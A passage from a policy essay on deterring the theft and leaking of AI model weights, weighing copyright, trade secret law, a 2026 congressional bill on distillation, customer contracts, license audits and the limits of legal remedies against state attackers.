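The consulting firm that built a service on the leaked weights is the closest match here to an under-licensed office. It has an address, clients and money, and the developer can test its service with fingerprint keys. In practical terms it would be the easiest to deter, but the developer has weaker legal claims against it than against the bank or its employee.

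The firm's lawyers might still advise against using the leaked model. Many software buyers seem to have paid because they could not rule out a lawsuit, though few ever faced one. A consultant's clients may also ask where its model came from. The gain from using leaked weights may also be small, because other developers give away capable models and the leaked one is useful only to the extent that it is better.

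Public authorities don't need a copyright in the weights to act against harmful uses. Henderson and Lemley point out that almost all licenses for open image models ban sexual images of people who haven't consented, but San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, sued the owners of websites that misused open models. A consulting firm that used a model only to summarize documents would have nothing to fear from such cases.

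### New law on stolen models

Washington's 2026 proposals mostly concern distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without holding the original weights.

The main proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress. It would have the State Department publish a list of foreign "model extraction" attackers and let the president freeze their American assets. The Commerce Department and other agencies would also consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS.

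The bill mentions weights in its statement of purpose, but as introduced it would do little about a leak from the bank. It defines an attack in terms of querying a model, which isn't necessary to copy the weights. It also covers only models whose weights the owner has not willingly shared with third parties, which arguably excludes a model installed at 40 companies. And its penalties apply to foreigners, so they probably wouldn't apply to the bank's employee.

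Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that the definition is too broad because it relies heavily on terms-of-service violations. Both criticisms can be right. A foreign researcher who broke a website's terms to train a small model might count as an attacker under the bill, while an American who posted the actual weights would not.

Congress has moved slowly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers who wanted to add AI provisions to the year-end defense bill were concentrating on chip exports. The distillation bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. A second bill would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidance for companies, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).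 *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation.

For stolen weights, the trade secret law behind the Ding sanctions is more useful than anything new. It doesn't depend on copyright, and it applies to people who benefit from a theft as well as those who commit it.

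### Are contracts enough for vetted customers?

Large companies arguably don't want to steal models, because they have assets, regulators and lawyers, and they want access to next year's model. A developer can also choose which companies get its weights, require them to take precautions, and check that they do. Few leaks from business customers are publicly known, and the best known, the leak of Mistral's Miqu model, did the company little visible harm.

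Software history supports the part of this argument about motives, since Grad's mainframe customers rarely stole on purpose. But vendors never needed every employee of every customer to comply. Contracts have also had little time to fail, because companies have been installing valuable models on their own machines for only a few years. A customer that secretly leaked weights to one buyer would not appear in any count of known leaks.

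### Can law make technical protection work better?

Another view is that encryption, sealed hardware and access logs protect the weights, while law gives people reasons to use them. Trade secret law already works this way, since it protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. RAND has studied how regulators in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, as possible models for AI developers. Its researchers concluded that a regime needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, some way to verify compliance, and penalties. A license audit is one way to verify compliance, so a developer could adapt software vendors' audits to inspect security instead of counting copies.

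Synopsys, whose programs reported unlicensed use, is the best software precedent, but some customers want weights on their own machines so that no data is sent outside. The Navy and the Defense Department both refused activation systems on their secure networks and then lost track of their copies. Vendors gave up most locks because paying customers hated them. If a developer required two signatures to move a file, a bank might choose another developer that required none.

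### Does law matter against the most capable attackers?

The argument that legal deterrence doesn't matter starts from RAND's top two classes of attacker. If the worst outcome is a rival government obtaining the weights, then lawsuits, audits and liability caps target the wrong people, because the thief can't be sued, won't be extradited and isn't motivated by money. On this view, any money spent on contracts would be better spent on guards and hardware.

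The software campaign's record abroad fits this view. SPA gave up in Malaysia, and China promised four times to remove pirated software from its own government offices. Software history is less useful for understanding espionage, because a government that wanted Lotus 1-2-3 could buy one copy for $495 and duplicate it. The theft of AMSC's turbine code is a closer comparison, and legal action recovered about a tenth of that loss.

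The argument also assumes that theft by a state is the outcome to worry about most. An intelligence service that steals weights has every reason to keep them to itself, whereas a bank employee who posts them on Hugging Face gives them to everyone, including that service. The service could then get them without a billion-dollar operation, so a developer that fears a foreign government still has to care whether its customers log access to the weights.
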